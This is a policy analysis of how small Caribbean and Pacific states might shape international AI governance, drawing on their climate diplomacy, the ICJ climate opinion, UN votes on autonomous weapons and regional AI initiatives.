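Antigua and Barbuda won its gambling case against the United States but could not make it pay. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so CARICOM's 14 independent members have 14. Small states have used their numbers to tighten the global climate goal and to put a legal question to the International Court of Justice. They could try the same with AI, though nearly all the leading companies are based in the United States and China.

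### How weak states influence strong ones

The American political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) that leaders of small states believe their countries can never have much effect on the international system, alone or in a small group. They therefore favour international organisations, where many weak states together can influence what others regard as acceptable. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), he explained how some allies got more from the United States than their size would suggest, by bargaining with the parts of the American government that needed them, such as a military service that wanted bases, and by finding supporters in Congress and business.

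Keohane's second argument fits a few Pacific states well. The Marshall Islands hosts an American missile range, and the United States has exclusive military access to Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia. These governments might get security advice or a private briefing on an AI model's dangers through the Pentagon. But they are unlikely to get a say in how American companies build models, because the officials who value this military access do not regulate AI.

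Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) examines how seven small, rich European countries, including Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands, adapted to outside change. They could neither control world markets nor do without them. They kept their economies open and used constant bargaining among government, employers and unions to compensate the people who lost out. On this view, Jamaica should spend less effort on influencing OpenAI and more on agreeing at home who will pay to retrain call-centre workers. Barbados has had a formal partnership among government, employers and unions since 1993, but few small developing states can afford compensation on a European scale.

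Christine Ingebritsen, in *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), described how Scandinavian countries changed other countries' ideas of proper conduct on the environment, foreign aid and peacemaking. They were credible partly because they already did at home what they recommended abroad. For AI, this would favour governments with a working policy of their own. Tonga might argue for the rights of communities that choose not to digitise sacred or oral knowledge, which UNDP officials consider largely absent from current debates. Its case would be stronger if its own ministries respected that choice when they bought AI systems.

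Tom Long's *Small States, Great Power?* (2017) sorts small states' sources of influence into three kinds. Intrinsic power comes from something the state has, such as oil or a strategic location, derivative power from persuading a larger state to act on its behalf, and collective power from joining with others. Small states have little intrinsic power over AI developers, as their search for a resource comparable to tuna shows. Long's scheme therefore points to coalitions that also recruit a few large countries, which is roughly how the islands changed the climate goal.

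### The 1.5°C goal

Small island and low-lying countries formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990, as governments were preparing to negotiate the first climate treaty. It has 39 members and no formal charter. Members take turns as chair, and the chair's diplomats in New York do most of the coordination. Outside lawyers and scientists, notably from the research institute Climate Analytics, have supplied expertise that small delegations lack. Since 2014 the alliance has run a fellowship that brings junior officials to New York for a year to learn how the negotiations work.

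Its best-known success took most of a decade. Many governments had settled on a limit of 2°C of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures, which low-lying island states considered too dangerous.

| Year | What happened to the 1.5°C goal |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The Copenhagen Accord uses 2°C and mentions 1.5°C only as a matter for later review |
| 2010 | Governments meeting in Cancún adopt 2°C and schedule a review of whether it is strict enough |
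| 2015 | The review finds that 2°C is not a safe level of warming |
| 2015 | In the Paris Agreement, governments promise to stay well below 2°C and pursue efforts to reach 1.5°C |
| 2018 | The UN's climate science panel, at governments' invitation, reports on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C |
| 2025 | The International Court of Justice treats 1.5°C as the parties' primary temperature goal |

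Several things helped the islands. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so larger countries could not outvote them. They all wanted the same number, which made it easier to agree among themselves. The review gave them scientific backing before the final negotiation. In Paris, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, also brought together a "High Ambition Coalition" that included the European Union and the United States.

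The islands had to make a concession to the United States, which wanted no legal liability for climate damage. Governments agreed in the decision accompanying the treaty that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for compensation claims.

Emissions have changed much less than the goal. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have kept rising since 2015, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average. Commonwealth leaders warned at their November 2026 summit that emissions were significantly off track, according to PINA's *Commonwealth leaders commit to climate finance, trade and Pacific resilience* (2026).

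The goal may still have made some difference. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, but many governments also adopted the 2018 report's date for reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, around 2050. That is a substantial effect for a coalition whose members emit well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, though the islands needed much more.

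### Vanuatu and the International Court of Justice

Vanuatu, which has about 330,000 people, could not have sued the largest emitters at the International Court of Justice without their consent. But the UN General Assembly can vote to ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, which does not require their consent. The opinion, though not binding, is an authoritative reading of existing law.

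The idea of asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on climate change came from 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in 2019. According to Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates*, Vanuatu's government adopted the idea in 2021 and spent 18 months winning support. More than 130 countries backed the request, PINA reported, and the UN General Assembly approved it unanimously in March 2023. The case drew submissions from 96 states and 11 international organisations, a record for an advisory case.

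In July 2025 the court ruled unanimously that states have a duty to protect the climate system, including by regulating private companies, and may be legally responsible if they fail. The islands also benefited unexpectedly from the Paris negotiations, because the judges used the 1.5°C goal to define what states owe one another.

Vanuatu then sought a resolution to put the opinion into practice, which was much harder. It worked with a core group of 12 other states, including Barbados, Jamaica and Palau as well as Kenya, Colombia and the Netherlands, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Island Times' *UN votes to support action on climate change despite U.S. opposition* (2026) describes American efforts to have the resolution withdrawn. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate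 Change* reports that the assembly rejected two proposed amendments and adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among the states that voted against it.

The resolution won that large majority only after negotiators had significantly altered the draft Vanuatu presented in January, according to Newswav's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing*. Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the vote but criticised the follow-up process for being unable to assess whether states comply or decide who is responsible.

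The request to the court committed no government to anything, so even governments that disliked the likely answer let it through. Opposition appeared when the next text might have had consequences. Some supporters have been slow to change their own policies. Pacific Islands Forum leaders endorsed the importance of the court's opinion at their 2026 meeting, but a critic quoted in Islands Business' *Forum outcomes highlight “complex and challenging strategic environment”* pointed out that Australia, a Forum member, was still expanding fossil fuel production.

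The opinion's practical value depends on who uses it. Judges in national courts can cite it against their own governments, and negotiators can cite it in climate talks. These effects take years and are hard to measure.

Vanuatu's campaign supports Ingebritsen's theory with one amendment. Vanuatu was credible mainly because cyclones and rising seas were already harming it, and less because it had a model climate policy. Few governments could claim that kind of credibility on AI today, since no small state has suffered an AI disaster. Australia has more of it than any small island state because of the Medicare breach.

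Small states could similarly ask the court what a government must do to stop companies on its territory from releasing AI systems that harm other countries. The court's climate opinion rested partly on a long-standing duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which is not specific to the climate. But the judges could also draw on three decades of climate treaties and a settled body of science. For AI they would have almost no treaties and far less agreement about the risks, so they might give an answer too general to be useful. A vague or narrow opinion would be worse for small states than none, because developers' home governments would cite it against them.

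### Autonomous weapons

Caribbean governments have negotiated together on autonomous weapons longer than on any other AI topic. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human decisions. In September 2023, at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago, CARICOM members adopted a declaration calling for a legally binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate others and keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The governments do not expect to build these weapons, but they worry that criminal gangs and armed groups could obtain them.

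The declaration followed a similar call that Latin American and Caribbean governments had made in Costa Rica that February. It gave CARICOM's diplomats one agreed position to take to New York, where Austria was preparing the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The assembly has voted on it in each of the following years:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
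| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations in New York that are open to every member |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish drafting the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |

All three resolutions would have passed easily without CARICOM's votes. The regional declarations probably mattered more, by showing that support for a treaty extended well beyond Austria and a few European allies. Russia voted against all three resolutions, and the United States supported the first but joined the opponents in 2025.

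No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The formal talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which only a few CARICOM members belong. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group also works by consensus, so Russia, India or the United States can block any result.

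When a few states block consensus on a treaty, its supporters can take it to a vote in the UN General Assembly. CARICOM campaigned for the Arms Trade Treaty because imported guns cause many deaths in the Caribbean. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013, but its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The United States later signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign. An autonomous weapons treaty adopted this way would probably start without the states most likely to use the weapons.

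Such a treaty could still affect countries that don't join it. Many governments and arms makers outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines stopped producing or exporting them. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the ban because they feared Russia. Norms against a weapon are weakest when governments think they need it, and governments may think they need autonomous weapons most of the time.

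### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly dealt with civilian AI separately. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which exclude military uses. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. The assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

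The panel has 40 seats for 193 countries, so most small states have no national on it. They gain more from its annual report, which summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and which any ministry can use. Members presented the first report in Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot demand information from developers, so it relies on public research and whatever companies choose to share. It therefore cannot replace the AI safety institutes that test models directly.

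Climate diplomacy suggests one way for a bloc to make better use of the AI panel. The UN's climate scientists wrote their 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming because governments had asked for it, and small islands cared most about the question. A bloc could similarly ask the AI panel how models perform in languages with few speakers, or what happens to countries that depend entirely on foreign developers. The panel would have to agree, and the answers would be less dramatic than projections of flooded islands, but they would put small states' problems in a document that larger governments read.

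### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's statement there, the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. It was the first AI meeting in which many small states had the same formal standing as the United States and China.

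A small state also helped to run it. The co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, and Egriselda López of El Salvador, which has about six million. This is the honest-broker role that Thorhallsson describes, and it gave the two ambassadors real influence over the agenda and the summary, but none over AI companies.

Developing countries also spoke through larger groups. Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, delivered the joint statement of China and the Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone. Blocs this large can secure attention, but they include both China, which builds frontier models,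 and countries that only buy them. A common position has to avoid anything China would object to, such as strict duties on developers.

According to participants' notes published by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), delegates from the Cayman Islands, a British territory without a UN vote, said that AI companies were arriving but local people were not trained for the jobs, which went to outsiders. Other speakers there wanted regional AI governance and a collective voice. Katzenstein would recognise the Caymans' complaint, and the islands' government could do more about it through training and work permits than any resolution could.

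Small states came away with statements and offers of help. The co-chairs' summary is their own account of the discussion, so it does not commit governments to anything. It lists four areas of emerging agreement, including that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit. CADE reports calls for more investment, but these calls do not commit any money.

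The most practical result was an improved online directory of the UN's own AI work. In the session recorded in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, officials said it covered 623 capacity-building initiatives by 66 UN bodies, with 2,468 mentions of individual countries, or about 13 per country. Only 87 of the initiatives, or 14%, involved more than one UN body. Most of the help was tools and research products, with far less training.

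A ministry with two digital officials might find 13 uncoordinated offers more of a burden than a benefit. A regional body could sort them for all its members and ask UN agencies to combine the courses. It could also ask for money to pay staff, since free tools are of limited use to governments with nobody to operate them.

The next session is in New York in May 2027. This should help small states because nearly all of them have diplomats there, while fewer have a mission in Geneva. They could prepare as AOSIS does, by choosing one or two requests and assigning each to a diplomat who follows it for several years.

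### The Digital Forum of Small States

Singapore has done more than any other small country to organise small states on digital policy. In 1992 it helped to set up the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that now has 108 members. Members generally had fewer than ten million people when they joined, a much looser definition of a small state than the World Bank's. In October 2022 Singapore added the Digital Forum of Small States, or Digital FOSS, for officials responsible for technology.

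Singapore and Rwanda published IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* in September 2024, after asking small states what they found difficult. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, grouped the answers into shortages of money, data and skilled people, and markets too small to give them economies of scale or a significant voice in AI's development. Contributors included Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago.

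The playbook contains national examples on four topics: skills and infrastructure, developing and using AI, building trust, and international cooperation. Estonia, for instance, trains 10% of its public employees in digital skills each year and has prepared AI courses for government managers. Officials in Suva could copy a training course fairly easily. Other examples depend on what a country already has, such as universities that can offer a master's degree in data science.

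Publishing examples is the least demanding form of pooling, since members give up nothing to take part. Digital FOSS also aims to amplify small states' collective voice, which would be harder. Its parent forum's 108 members are a majority of the UN's 193, so in theory they could pass any ordinary resolution without other votes. But they include Switzerland and Denmark as well as Fiji. EU members coordinate their positions in Brussels, and Singapore has a testing institute and a large technology industry to protect. The forum would therefore find it much harder than AOSIS to agree on demands that cost somebody money.

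The forum's breadth is more useful for spreading an idea that a smaller group has already worked out. If CARICOM and Pacific governments drafted a short resolution on AI incidents, the forum would be a good place to look for co-sponsors.

There is encouraging research on this kind of diplomacy by larger regional groups. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarises a Cambridge study of 327 AI policy documents and press releases from four international groups. The researchers concluded that a group can gain influence by hosting discussions between competing powers, citing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as an example. But ASEAN's members have nearly 700 million people, so American and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to attend its meetings. The documents are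 also better evidence of what governments intend than of what companies do afterwards.

### The Commonwealth summit of 2026

The Commonwealth is smaller than the Forum of Small States and better connected to countries with AI expertise. Its 2026 summit was held from 1 to 4 November in Antigua and Barbuda, the least populous country ever to host one. At a separate meeting on small states, ministers discussed how to amplify those countries' priorities in international forums, according to a Commonwealth (2026) press release.

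AI was not prominent among the results. The Commonwealth's (2026) announcement of the final communiqué highlighted trade, investment, renewable energy and skills for young people, with half a billion US dollars in new commitments, and did not mention AI. PINA's account of the communiqué concentrates on climate finance, Pacific maritime boundaries and trade. These are sensible priorities for governments worried about debt and hurricanes, but they take up the time of the same few diplomats who would handle AI.

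The Commonwealth's value for AI governance may lie in its contacts, since five of its members have institutes in the international testing network. Those five governments would find it awkward to ignore a request from the Commonwealth's 33 small members for access to test results. The request would also be a much smaller demand than a treaty, and ministers could agree to it without a signature from Washington or any developer.

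### Do votes change what developers do?

A sceptic would say that none of this constrains the companies. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, let alone companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still mainly in the United States and China. The United States voted against the scientific panel, the climate resolution and the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. If a developer's home government rejects a rule, 140 other governments may have no practical way to apply it to that developer.

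This objection is stronger for AI than for climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement among 140 countries would reduce emissions somewhat even if the largest emitter refused to join. If 140 countries with no frontier developers agreed on how to train frontier models safely, very little would change.

Speed is another problem. Vanuatu's campaign took seven years from the students' proposal to the 2026 resolution, and the islands needed six years after the Copenhagen summit just to get 1.5°C into a treaty. Developers release new models every few months, so a rule about a particular model or technique would be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it.

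Defenders of UN diplomacy have a partial answer. The climate resolution is not legally binding, but Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes it as states affirming what they believe international law requires of them. Courts and later negotiators can build on such statements, as the judges did with the Paris goal, and national legislators can borrow them. When Australia or Canada writes an AI law, a text endorsed by 150 governments makes an unfamiliar duty on developers look more ordinary, and companies want to keep access to those markets.

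Votes can also influence the governments that cast them. Most of the world's police forces, hospitals and armies will use AI that somebody else built. Governments do not need a developer's consent to agree not to buy autonomous weapons that target people, or not to use facial recognition on protesters. Whether they keep the promise depends on domestic politics, but the American and Chinese governments cannot stop them from keeping it.

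A bloc will therefore have most effect when it asks for something that home governments can accept easily and that small states can check for themselves. A promise to notify them of serious AI incidents meets both conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, so their governments would have little reason to resist a similar promise to other countries. Small states could ask for the same deadline for Australia and Tuvalu, and publicly record every late or missing report. They would still depend on developers to find and admit the incidents, but they would have a promise to cite when an incident came to light, which Australia did not have in September 2026.

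## What Caribbean and Pacific governments have agreed on AI

Before small states can ask developers or other governments for prompt incident reports, they have to agree among themselves on what to ask for. By December 2026, neither the Caribbean nor the Pacific had agreed on anything that specific. Pacific leaders had endorsed AI principles. The Caribbean governments' own task force had made much more detailed recommendations, but the heads of government had apparently not adopted them.

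### The Caribbean AI Task Force

Telecommunications ministers created the Caribbean AI Task Force at a conference of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU). They gave it one year to recommend AI policies that the region's governments could share and to organise a regional forum on AI. The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) came out that December. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026), the task force launched its final report, after a round of consultation, at the forum in Trinidad and Tobago in July 2026, where the CTU called for a structured regional framework. The UWI (2026), the regional university whose AI centre supplied the task force's chair, called the final report a landmark.

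The task force's mandate came indirectly from CARICOM's heads of government. In 2014 they called for a Single ICT Space, a plan to remove national barriers to communications and digital services, and in 2017 they approved a roadmap for it. The task force was to apply that plan to AI. The plan is not an encouraging precedent, since members' data protection laws still differ widely nine years after the heads approved the roadmap. Telecommunications ministers also cannot commit their colleagues in finance, health or justice, whose departments will buy much of the AI.

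The group's members included CARICOM's deputy secretary-general, academics, an IBM executive and an ITU official. Judging by the published list, officials or regulators from only six CARICOM states took part: Antigua and Barbuda, The Bahamas, Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. Eleven CARICOM members had no AI strategy, finished or in development, and no UNESCO readiness assessment. Only two of them, Grenada and Guyana, had an official in the group. The governments with the most left to do therefore had little part in writing the advice, although they could comment on the interim version.

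### The task force's diagnosis

The Caribbean AI Task Force describes gaps in representation, coordination, implementation and research. It considers CARICOM's lack of a collective position on AI the most serious problem. Each Caribbean state deals with the large developers alone, while the European Union has its AI Act and the African Union has a continental strategy.

The task force's comparison of CARICOM with other blocs is partly overstated. At one point it writes that no other bloc of comparable standing lacks a binding AI instrument, but its own list contains only two binding ones, the EU's act and a Council of Europe convention. The African Union's strategy and the guidance from ASEAN and the Organization of American States are non-binding. Elsewhere the task force says, more accurately, that CARICOM has no collective AI instrument of any kind, although its members did adopt a declaration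 on autonomous weapons in 2023. Four members (Jamaica, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname) also signed the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding Latin American statement on AI, in October 2023.

Governments have done somewhat more individually. No member had a national AI strategy in force in early 2026, but Trinidad and Tobago had created a ministry with responsibility for AI and The Bahamas was developing a strategy. Jamaica and Antigua and Barbuda had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment. The task force lists Suriname in one passage among the states that had begun or finished an assessment, but in a later table as having none.

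### Minimum standards and oversight

The final report makes seven recommendations, on subjects from data centres to hurricane warnings. The most important for regulation is that CARICOM adopt a common AI governance framework based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The framework would set minimum standards for transparency, classifying AI systems by risk, and public purchasing. Each government would have some freedom in applying them.

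Starting from the UNESCO text should save years of negotiation, because all 193 UNESCO members, including every independent CARICOM state, had already adopted it. But the text supports general principles such as fairness and human oversight without specifying, for example, how many errors a clinic's speech-recognition system may make. CARICOM would still have to negotiate standards specific enough for a hospital or supplier to follow.

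The task force wants AI systems assessed for unequal performance across Caribbean languages, dialects and population groups before any public body uses them. This is a good rule, but the 15-person testing unit sketched earlier could check only about 14 products a year if it tested the main public models once, which is fewer than one per CARICOM government. The rule would be feasible only if it applied first to the riskiest uses, such as diagnosis or decisions about welfare benefits.

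The task force recommends giving oversight to an existing regional body rather than necessarily creating a new one, since policies last longest in institutions that outlive changes of government. Its examples are the CTU, the Caribbean Development Bank and IMPACS (CARICOM's crime and security agency), but it does not choose between them. Each would do a different job. The bank could finance testing but has no regulatory experience, while IMPACS would probably concentrate on crime. The CTU knows the subject best, but it advises governments and cannot withhold licences or money.

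The Caribbean Examinations Council, which sets school-leaving exams for most of the English-speaking Caribbean, published a policy on generative AI in 2024. It could introduce and apply the policy without waiting for fifteen parliaments, because schools have to accept its rules if they want their pupils to sit its exams. Regional AI rules will be easiest to introduce where a shared body already controls something that people need.

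The interim report went further in places. It proposed a Caribbean Data Commons, regional high-performance computing, and model laws that each parliament could enact with small changes. The final recommendations do not mention model laws and call only for institutions to explore whether shared computing is feasible. Dropping the model laws looks like a mistake, since the Eastern Caribbean's banking reform began with a model law that six parliaments had enacted within nine months.

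### Procurement and a single voice

The task force wants governments to use public purchasing to try out the region's AI standards. Ministries would begin with a few low-risk uses, such as answering routine questions from citizens, and leave welfare decisions and policing until later. Suppliers would have to promise basic transparency and let officials audit their systems. Governments would share what they learned with the rest of CARICOM, and development banks would help finance the projects, because many Caribbean states are too rich to qualify for the cheapest loans.

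Cabinets could adopt most of this without new laws. The task force recommends common purchasing standards but not joint purchasing, although nine Eastern Caribbean members have bought medicines jointly for decades. Without a joint contract, a supplier could still give Barbados better terms than Dominica, or refuse Dominica altogether.

At the UN, the task force wants CARICOM to appoint one coordinated representation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, instead of members attending separately or not at all. The final report came out about two weeks after the Dialogue's first session, so CARICOM's diplomats have until the second session, in May 2027, to agree on a request. The task force is more hesitant about a CARICOM agreement on AI. It asks the region only to "evaluate the case" for one, which is an oddly weak response to what it calls the most consequential gap in the report.

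### Frontier risks and missing costs

The final report hardly discusses the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Its introduction summarises a July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which covered autonomous agents, cyber risks to critical infrastructure and the danger that testing methods are falling behind. None of the seven recommendations addresses these issues. The task force proposes a regional response to AI-generated disinformation, but no plan for cyberattacks that criminals carry out with AI models and no register of AI failures.

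The Caribbean's focus on language, jobs and public services is understandable, because the region has better evidence on those subjects and cannot test frontier models for dangerous abilities. But its governments would still have to deal with the consequences if a model helped someone shut down a port or a hospital. They could at least decide who would receive a developer's warning and who would act on it.

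Public debate has since moved towards these risks. In September, the Jamaica Gleaner's *Regulating AI* (2026) urged a full and open debate in Jamaica on guard rails, citing renewed fears of an AI catastrophe and calls to slow the technology down.

The lack of a budget is also awkward because the task force argues that Caribbean AI commitments fail when they lack cost estimates, an institution in charge, a sequence of steps and monitoring. Its recommendations have some sequence, such as starting with low-risk services, but no cost estimates or deadlines.

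Some donor money is available. The task force says its interim report helped shape a UN Development Programme and CARICOM programme on AI for 2026–2030. The World Bank is financing a US$94 million digital project in the Eastern Caribbean, and the Inter-American Development Bank approved a technical programme on AI in 2025. These lenders and agencies have their own priorities, so without a costed plan from CARICOM, the region may get whichever projects they prefer to fund.

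### Whether CARICOM's leaders have acted

The heads of government met in St Kitts and Nevis in February 2026, two months after the interim report. CARICOM's *Communique* (2026) mentions AI once, listing it with housing, air links and e-government as subjects on which the heads proposed closer technical cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, did tell the meeting that technology was changing economies faster than the region was updating its rules and skills.

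CARICOM's ICT ministers met in June to discuss digital development. Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, who leads on science and technology for CARICOM's heads of government, urged the ministers to move from policy discussions to "measurable implementation" (CARICOM, 2026). He also argued that no member could manage the digital transition alone.

The heads met again in Saint Lucia from 5 to 8 July. In *Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis*, the Bahamian leader listed the issues that mattered most there, including climate finance, security, Haiti, Cuba and the future of CARICOM. His list did not include AI. The heads could not have adopted the final report then, because the task force launched it about two weeks later.

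They do not appear to have announced a decision on the report since. Their regular meetings usually take place in February and July, so the delay does not yet mean they have rejected it. If the report is not on the agenda in early 2027, CARICOM will probably go to the UN session that May without a position of its own.

### CARICOM's implementation gap

Even if all fifteen CARICOM heads of government agreed on a decision, it would have to go through each member's constitutional procedures before it created legal rights and duties for people there. The Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas, CARICOM's founding law since 2001, requires this, and in practice a parliament usually has to pass a law. CARICOM has no equivalent of the European Commission, which can propose laws that apply in every member state and take governments to court for ignoring them.

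The Caribbean Court of Justice, which interprets the CARICOM treaty, has enforced a regional decision that a government had not put into its own law. CARICOM heads of government agreed in 2007 that their nationals could generally stay in one another's countries for six months, but in 2011 Barbados refused entry to Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican. The court ruled in 2013 that the decision bound Barbados, and awarded Myrie damages. A clear CARICOM decision on AI might therefore be enforceable against a government. It would not bind a developer or a hospital's software supplier, so governments would still need national law to regulate them.

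CARICOM governments have known for decades that they struggle to implement what they agree. In 1992 the West Indian Commission, which the heads of government had appointed, recommended a permanent executive to carry out their decisions, but they declined to create it. They accepted the idea in principle in 2003 but never put it into practice. The single economy they first planned for 1993 is still unfinished, and in 2011 they put part of the work on hold. In February 2026 they appointed four heads of government to review how CARICOM's institutions are governed and financed. That July the outgoing chair, Terrance Drew, again called for better implementation, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Strengthen integration for future generations, outgoing CARICOM chair charges* (2026).

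CARICOM's recent experience with free movement is more hopeful. In July 2023 the heads of government promised free movement for nearly all CARICOM nationals by March 2024, but they missed the date. In October 2025 four members (Barbados, Belize, Dominica, and St Vincent and the Grenadines) introduced it among themselves under rules that let a smaller group cooperate more closely. An AI testing unit could start the same way, and four or five founders would already get most of the savings from sharing its fixed costs.

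The other change is a treaty amendment on trade rules that the heads adopted in February 2026. Once in force, it will let a council of ministers update the technical list that determines which goods count as made in CARICOM. An AI agreement could copy this by putting its principles in the treaty and its technical requirements in a schedule that ministers can revise. Otherwise, every change to a testing standard might need another round of signatures.

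### Data protection as a warning

Data protection laws show where regional ambitions for AI could get stuck. They regulate how companies and governments handle personal information, and the task force wants a common level of protection before members share data to build AI. By its count, eleven of the fifteen CARICOM members have passed such a law, but few have made it work:

| How far the law has got | Members |
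|---|---|
| No national law | Dominica, Haiti, Montserrat |
| Draft only | Suriname |
| Passed but never brought into force | St Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Passed but only partly or not fully in force | Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Enacted, with no working regulator recorded | Grenada, Saint Lucia, St Kitts and Nevis |
| In force, with a commissioner | The Bahamas, Barbados, Jamaica |

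The Bahamas and St Vincent and the Grenadines both passed privacy laws in 2003. The Bahamas has long had a commissioner, but St Vincent has not brought its law into force in 23 years. Limited capacity is only part of the explanation, because St Vincent was among the first four states to introduce free movement. Voters are more likely to notice whether they can work in Barbados than whether the privacy act is in force.

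The three countries with working laws have about half the population of the English-speaking and Dutch-speaking Caribbean, so a data-sharing scheme could begin with them. If governments require a common legal standard before any regional work on AI, they may wait a very long time. They do not need a data law in Dominica, for example, to take a joint position at the UN or test how well a chatbot understands Creole.

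### The Pacific principles

Pacific governments took an AI text from ministers to leaders in about six weeks. Their ICT ministers discussed AI and online safety in July 2026, according to PINA's *Pacific ICT Ministers focus on digital progress, AI and online safety* (2026). Foreign ministers backed the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles in August, and leaders endorsed them at the Pacific Islands Forum's annual meeting in Koror, Palau, which ended on 3 September. Devpolicy's *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* says this formally added AI and "digital sovereignty" to the regional agenda.

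Ligaiula (2026) reported from Koror that Pacific leaders want AI to be "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values". They called for transparency, accountability, safety and meaningful human oversight, and for the protection of Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge. They want technology to reduce inequality. They also raised the energy use and environmental effects of digital infrastructure, which Caribbean discussions of AI governance have emphasised less.

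The principles will guide a Pacific AI Governance Framework, which leaders are due to consider in 2027. PINA (2026) reported that foreign ministers want the principles tested and adapted before then. Testing could be the most useful part of the plan if officials apply the principles to real cases. Kiribati, for example, uses satellites and AI to find illegal fishing. Human oversight there might mean an officer must check the evidence before the government fines a boat. Protecting traditional knowledge might mean a company needs permission from the community as well as a ministry before it trains a model on recorded chants.

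Without such cases, the principles will have little effect. No member has to pass a law, pay for anything or refuse a product because of them, which probably explains why leaders agreed so quickly. The 2027 framework will be harder to negotiate because it has to settle who tests AI systems, who pays and whether members must report on what they have done.

The Forum has gone a little further on social media. Ministers supported a phased regional approach to online safety that includes shared policy principles, practical training and talks with digital platforms. The talks could be the first time Pacific countries deal with technology companies as a group, and leaders could later include AI developers.

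Standards Australia, the national standards body, also has an AI project covering six Pacific countries. Technical standards are usually voluntary, but a ministry can require a supplier to meet one without waiting for a new law. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI systems, and independent certifiers can check whether a company follows it. Certification would save small governments some work, but it covers a company's procedures and does not show whether a particular model understands Tongan.

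Undersea cables now reach every Forum member, so more people will be able to use AI services that their governments cannot yet assess. Leaders also supported a Pacific office for the ITU, which was due to make a final decision in November. The office could help with training and technical advice but would have no authority over AI companies.

### Shared aviation inspectors

The Pacific already has a regional body that shares scarce technical staff. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, began work under a treaty that took effect in 2005 and has about ten island states as members. Small aviation authorities cannot keep a full set of inspectors busy, so the office lends them specialists who examine airlines, aircraft maintenance and airports. The inspector reports to the national authority, which decides whether to issue or renew a certificate.

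The office works much like ECTEL, which handles telephone licences in the Eastern Caribbean, and has had similar troubles. Its founders expected inspection fees to cover much of its cost, but a few small airlines could not provide enough work. From 2013 the World Bank paid for a reform project to strengthen it. The office has lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that members value the inspectors even though they have struggled to pay for them.

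It has not led to a single Pacific aviation regulator. In August 2026, foreign ministers were still supporting a new working group on a regional regulatory approach, and a regional aviation framework is still being developed. Aviation has an advantage over AI because international auditors check whether governments supervise their airlines properly, and a country that does badly can lose flights or tourists.

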